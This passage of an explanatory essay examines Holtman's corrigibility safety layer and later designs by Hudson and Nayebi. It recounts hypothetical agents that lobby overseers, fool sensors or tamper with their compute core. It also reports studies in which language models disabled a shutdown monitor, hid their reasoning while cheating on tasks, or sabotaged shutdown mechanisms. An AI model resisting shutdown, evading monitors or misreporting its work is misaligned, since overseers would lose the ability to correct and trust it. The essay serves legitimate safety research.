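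To restore the maintenance, Holtman adds a penalty to the petrol payload R_P:

R_PM(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) − 10,000 if V_E(x) < 5, and R_P(x, x′) otherwise.

V_E(x) is the utility that an agent rewarded for electric cars could expect from the present state of the world. It falls to zero when the electric machinery breaks. The agent plans as if its current payload will last forever, so it foresees penalties from step 10 onwards and gives up one step's production to avoid them. It still doesn't account for a future change of payload, but its current goal now gives it a reason to maintain the machinery. Holtman, who used an earlier form of this penalty in 2019, says it creates no new incentive to lobby because it doesn't depend on when people change the payload.

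This penalty protects only the ability to make electric cars. If people might one day want the factory to make paperclips, they need a more general version:

R_PF(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) + Σ C_i(V_i(x)).

The sum runs over a set of possible future payloads. For each one, V_i(x) measures how well an agent could pursue that payload from the present state, and C_i turns a low value into a penalty. Holtman notes the resemblance to work by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, who penalise an agent for changes in its ability to pursue other goals, some of them chosen at random. They wanted to prevent irreversible damage to the agent's surroundings, whereas Holtman wants to keep the agent's own sensors and machinery adaptable.

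The size of the penalty matters too. In 2019, Holtman considered another penalty of 10,000 points, for any change to the agent's reward function. He warned that if such a penalty is too high, an agent in a world as complicated as ours might divert a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail, since it would have reason to give in to even an implausible threat. An agent with a large penalty for losing its flexibility could have the same weaknesses.

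People also have to decide in advance which abilities are worth preserving, even though the terminal exists because they can't foresee everything they will want. Since the penalties are part of the payload, people can revise their choices through the terminal at any time, but this won't restore machinery that the agent has already allowed to break.

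## Whether the design carries over to learning systems and real machines

The agents in the car factory know exactly how their world works, and nothing can damage their compute core. No real machine has either advantage. Holtman addresses both problems in the long version of the 2020 paper by designing an agent that has to learn how its world behaves and sketching the buildings that would house it.

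### Indifference from the first step

The learning agent has limited memory and observes the world only through its sensors. It works with an estimate X instead of the true state x. X is a finite set of probability distributions over things the agent might measure, such as the position of a robot's gripper. At each step, the agent receives the terminal's signals i and p, updates X from its latest sensor readings and chooses an action. The payload reward function now scores these estimates.

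The agent also records what happened at earlier steps, and a machine-learning system fits two prediction functions to that record. P_I predicts the next payload, and P_X predicts the next estimate of everything else:

P_L(i′p′X′ | ipX, a) = P_I(i′ | ipX, a) · P_X(X′ | X, a) if p′ = i, and 0 otherwise.

The proof of S2 splits the true probabilities in almost the same way, but in the learned model P_X takes only X and the action as inputs, so the model cannot represent any effect of the signals inside the core on the rest of the world, as C2 requires. The model also gives zero probability to any future in which p misreports the previous payload, as C1 requires. Both conditions were previously assumptions about the world, but the agent's software now guarantees them inside the agent's model.

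The agent looks n steps ahead in this model and picks the action with the highest expected container reward. Holtman's proofs cover every set of transition probabilities, including badly wrong ones. S2 therefore holds from the moment people switch the agent on, when its record is empty and its predictions may be random. It holds even if a faulty terminal scrambles p, although Holtman suspects that some learning systems would then predict less well. A rule about harm in the world can't offer this guarantee, because an agent with a penalty for breaking vases may break several before it learns what knocks them over.

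This guarantee is narrow. An untrained agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it may still drive a robot into the terminal because it can't predict where the robot will go. S1 holds in a weaker form, in which the agent acts like an n-step planner with the same faulty predictions and a permanent payload. Holtman sees no fundamental obstacle to proving that the agent's behaviour approaches the ideal as it learns, but he leaves that proof to others. He presents the design as evidence that the layer is compatible with machine learning, but he doesn't simulate the design. As specified, the planner scores every sequence of n actions. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 sequences, so a working version would need shortcuts that the proofs don't cover.

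Holtman avoids Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of estimated values for its actions and corrects them using the rewards it receives. The paper's reason is that an agent with random values in its table is unlikely to satisfy S2 at the start. In the online discussion of the paper, he gave the more worrying reason that a Q-learner with the container reward function could develop a drive to reverse or block updates. A Q-learner tends to repeat whatever earned it high rewards before, and reversing or blocking an update returns it to situations it knows well. A reward function that is safe in a planner can therefore be dangerous in another kind of learner.

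Learning can also give the agent new ways to put pressure on people. Repeated interventions may bias what it learns, and this bias may make later interventions more or less likely. Holtman compares this effect to lobbying. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that designers can make such a bias fade in one case, if interventions become ever rarer. That condition may not hold when people keep improving a payload.

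Designers may penalise uncertainty so that the agent gathers information and doesn't gamble with the factory's output. This creates another pressure, because the agent then gains if the people around it become more predictable. It won't press them to use the terminal predictably, but it may try to influence anything else they do that affects production. Holtman points out that road safety engineers also make drivers more predictable. If the pressure became incompatible with people's freedom or dignity, he would use the terminal to change the penalty.

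### Protecting the compute core

Holtman's proofs hold in every environment, so he doesn't have to describe the factory's surroundings accurately. But his model places the compute core outside the environment, so he assumes that the core keeps working.

To make this assumption more realistic, Holtman puts the core in its own building some distance from the factory, and the terminal even further away. Long, mostly underground cables connect the core to the terminal and the factory. The agent also controls mobile robots by radio, and it could drive one into the core building. Holtman therefore surrounds the core with a safety zone like the one he proposed in 2019. Sensors on the core monitor this zone, which is five metres of mostly empty space. Any new object in it triggers a penalty in the payload and an alarm for human responders. If the power fails, a backup supply gives the agent time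 to shut down safely.

The penalty has to outweigh what the agent could gain by tampering. An agent rewarded for the number of cars a sensor counts could dig up the sensor's cable and feed in false numbers. Encryption protects the cable, but the agent could still attack the core. Holtman therefore caps the production reward at twice the rate people expect and makes the penalty large enough to cancel the most the agent could earn under that cap.

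For example, if the factory earns 10 points a step through honest work and γ is 0.9, that work is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 points over an unlimited future. Without a cap, false counts worth a million points a step would bring ten million. With a cap of 20 points a step, they would bring at most 200, so a penalty slightly above 200 would remove any gain from tampering. Holtman again warns against an enormous penalty, because the agent's efforts to guard the core could endanger people who never intended to attack it.

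He also suggests a decoy, a button inside the factory with the same kind of sensors around it. The payload gives a high reward for pressing the button without setting off the sensors, and pressing it shuts the agent down. If the agent finds a way to fool the sensors, it has reason to try that method on the button before the core.

The agent could still stage fake cars in front of the counting sensor. To correct this, Holtman relies on the terminal, which lets people upload a better payload once they notice the fake cars. The safety layer reduces the agent's incentive to keep them from noticing.

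### The polka-dot robot

The breach penalty deters the agent only if the agent expects to incur it. Holtman imagines an agent that considers painting pink polka dots on one of its robots, driving it into the core building and injecting false production figures. The agent has never seen how the sensors respond to such a robot, and its learning system wrongly predicts only a 0.027 per cent chance of triggering the penalty at each step. The agent therefore goes ahead. The tampering corrupts the core's software, S2 stops holding, and a few steps later the factory explodes and kills people nearby.

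In the previous example, the penalty is far too small to deter the agent. If the robot spends ten steps in the building, the expected penalty is 200 × 10 × 0.00027, or about half a point, while the agent expects to gain up to 100 points more than it would from honest work. Deterring it would take a penalty of about 37,000 points, which might make the agent neglect its cars to guard the core.

Holtman considers this sequence of errors unlikely. He expects any commercially viable learning system to predict that radar will detect a robot in the building, which looks easy compared with the predictions a self-driving car must make. In his story, the sensors do detect the robot when it enters, so the agent would also have to fail to learn from this in time. The decoy might also help, because if the agent made the same mistake about the button's sensors, it would probably send the robot there first.

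But this planner can be unsafe even if its predictions are good on average, because it compares a vast number of plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. An error that hides a penalty raises a plan's predicted value, so the search tends to favour plans that the agent is wrong about.

In a second thought experiment, the agent speeds up the production line without foreseeing that this will make the factory explode 20 minutes later. Nobody tampers with the core, and S1 and S2 hold throughout. Holtman thinks this risk is harder to estimate. Engineers can use simulations to test whether a learning system recognises an intruder in an empty room, but they can't simulate every way a factory might fail. The problem is worse for an agent that works directly with people, who also learn and react to what it does.

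### Safety factors and safety cultures

Holtman argues that engineers already know how to act when they can't remove all uncertainty. The designer of a steel bridge simulates its loads and requires the force on every beam to stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, such as 3. The factor covers variations in the steel, which the manufacturer can measure well, and extreme weather, which is harder to predict. It also covers oscillations from wind and traffic interacting with the bridge deck, a risk that analysis and simulation can't fully resolve.

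No calculation proves that 3 is enough, so the designer relies on what Holtman calls a safety culture, a shared set of written and unwritten rules for making safety decisions under fundamental uncertainty. These rules cover which tests a design must pass and where expert judgement is acceptable. They also reflect social values. For example, car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft designers do. Holtman expects existing industries to adapt their own safety cultures to AGI rather than share a new one. He thinks choices such as the size of the zone around the core belong to a safety culture and not to an academic paper, so he doesn't claim that five metres is the right size.

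This is a sensible account of how people make dangerous machines safer without making them perfectly safe. Bridge builders, though, developed their rules over a long time, partly by learning from collapses. Holtman acknowledges that disasters have shaped safety cultures, but people may not get to learn from an AGI disaster. A planner can also find a gap in its restrictions by looking for high rewards, whereas a bridge doesn't search for loads its designers overlooked.

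Holtman contrasts his approach with the embedded agency programme that Demski and Garrabrant set out in 2019. Like him, they start from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, but they hope to make progress by solving old conceptual puzzles about self-reference. Holtman calls this agenda highly speculative because it depends on breakthroughs. He prefers to work with established mathematics and engineering.

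He is more receptive to Stuart Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* (2019) to build an agent that is uncertain about its true objective. If people try to switch such an agent off, it can take this as evidence that its current plan is bad for them, so it has a reason to let them. Holtman's agent is certain of its goal and defers because of bureaucratic blindness. Holtman suggests that the two methods could complement each other, since they may fail in different situations, provided that someone can keep the uncertainty stable while the agent learns. Hudson points out that Russell's agent must already be trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. Holtman's layer, by contrast, works with any bounded payload.

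### The 2021 exchange

In 2021, Holtman published an online overview of research on corrigibility and cited his 2019 paper as an example of progress since 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, replied that he had not yet looked at Holtman's paper but would be very surprised if it lived up to the claims in its abstract. Alex Turner, the lead author of the work on penalising lost abilities, had read about six pages of it and agreed that the claims were big.

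The abstract says Holtman shows how to add corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". Turner objected that the paper proves a formal property and then uses the everyday word for it, when the property might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. Holtman replied that this description was broadly correct and that the practice was normal in mathematical writing. His abstract limits the proof to "non-hostile universes", and he intended only to reduce the risk of failure. He thought his critics were hoping for perfect safety in all circumstances, which nobody can provide.

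Turner also asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 could tell a person pressing the stop button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that the agent doesn't need to, since any press should stop it. He would rather accept an occasional accidental stop than trust a learned detector to work in every emergency.

Two of Turner's objections concerned real systems. He expected an AGI built with existing methods to be much messier than the agents in the proofs, with no explicit utility function to maximise. He also doubted that people could rely on testing an AGI and then keeping it in familiar conditions, since they might not survive the tests and can't stop the world from changing. Holtman replied that people could keep a paperclip-making agent inside its factory and keep disruptive people and new technologies out. He would combine physical barriers, overseers with a kill switch,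 penalties in the reward function and automatic safety interlocks. He advised against building any agent that might rebuild its own reasoning from the ground up.

Turner was right about the wording, since a reader could easily read the abstract as a guarantee of how a deployed machine will behave. The agent in the car factory section meets the formal requirements and still lobbies. Holtman's answer about familiar conditions is reasonable for a machine that does one job in one building, but it helps little with an agent that people want to use everywhere. He had no comparable answer to the point about explicit utility functions, and that point matters most for current systems.

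### Two later designs

Later researchers have tried to relax some of Holtman's assumptions. In 2023, Carey and Everitt moved the focus from the agent's incentives to whether people can use their control well. According to Hudson, they also required the agent to keep a human informed enough to request a shutdown when it would help. Indifference alone doesn't achieve this, because it gives the agent no reason to report a fault that would lead people to replace its goal.

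Hudson presented *Corrigibility Transformation* at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The paper briefly mentions Holtman's 2020 design and raises the objection about isolated signals described earlier. Like Holtman, Hudson has the agent score its actions as if it could keep its old goal, but uses a different method. Hudson first lets the agent refuse any update without using resources, so it no longer has a reason to use them to prevent one. Hudson then replaces the agent's reward with the long-term value that each action would have under the old goal if the agent refused updates. The agent gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting, and it maximises only this immediate reward.

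The coffee robot from the first section shows the effect. Suppose that the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the old goal | Hudson's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and refuse the upload | 10 | 10 |
| Carry on and accept the upload | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| Lock the door and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Lock the door and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot keeps making coffee and accepts the upload. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on the agent's own goal. To prove that the method doesn't reduce performance, Hudson also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent holds. This assumption closely resembles C2.

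The method also depends on the agent losing nothing by refusing an update. If Hudson's agent expected people to attack after a refusal, as in Holtman's car factory, the residual incentive to delay the request could return, even though the agent would accept the update when it came.

Hudson tested the method on agents that learn in small grid worlds. In one experiment, the agent had to cross a tile that usually sent a shutdown request through the proper channel. Across 64 training runs, agents with the new reward accepted shutdown about 90 per cent of the time, close to the maximum. Agents with ordinary rewards, or with an added reward for shutting down, did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

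In another experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them. When they could, the models disabled the monitor in 73 per cent of cases. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, they did so in 1 per cent. This is weak evidence about the method, because the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", and they may simply have followed that instruction. More interestingly, they almost entirely stopped hiding their reasoning, which they had done in 16 to 17 per cent of cases, though the prompt may explain this too.

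Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first posted in 2025, takes a different approach and doesn't cite Holtman. Nayebi notes that indifference methods remove some incentives to resist shutdown but don't ensure that an agent is honest or that the agents it creates are corrigible. The proposed agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that the task can never outweigh the safety goals. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy is to wait for human approval and keep the switch working.

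For longer runs, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the probability of failure when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly. This result depends on the severe assumption that each of three safety margins exceeds 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)γ/(1 − γ), where the α's are the weights in decreasing order and B is the largest possible task reward. One of the margins is at most α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, compared with 0.9 for the coffee robot, so the agent must almost ignore the future.

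Nayebi reports no experiments and says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi's design penalises the agent for changing its own values or getting people to change them. This protects the safety goals, but it also protects the task itself, which Holtman wants people to be able to replace at any time.

### Applying the layer to language-model agents

Today's language-model agents lack the parts that Holtman's safety layer depends on. Developers use rewards to adjust a model's weights during training, but the finished model normally chooses its actions without using a reward function. An input terminal would so have no payload reward function to replace, and the agent would have no values V_p and V_i to balance. People can give the model a new instruction, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will follow the instruction or be indifferent to receiving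 it.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on the wording of the instruction to allow shutdown. They were also less likely to obey that instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. A balancing term can correct this behaviour only if a reward function controls the model's choices.

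To use Holtman's layer, engineers would have to build a planner around the language model. The model could predict the consequences of possible actions, a separate payload could score those consequences, and other software could choose the action with the best score. Holtman allows any learning system to be the predictor. But engineers would have to keep the payload out of the predictor's input, as C2 requires, and prevent the model from acting except through the planner. They would also have to check that the model's predictions weren't skewed in favour of actions it had learned to prefer.

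Hudson suggests training language models with the transformed reward, which might teach them the behaviour more robustly than a prompt does. In 2020, Holtman also considered agents that learn their goals from human feedback, so their real utility function lies somewhere inside the learning system. He suggested adding his layer to such an agent as an independent emergency off switch. People can already cut a language model's power or revoke its access without a balancing term, but this doesn't make the model less inclined to stop them.
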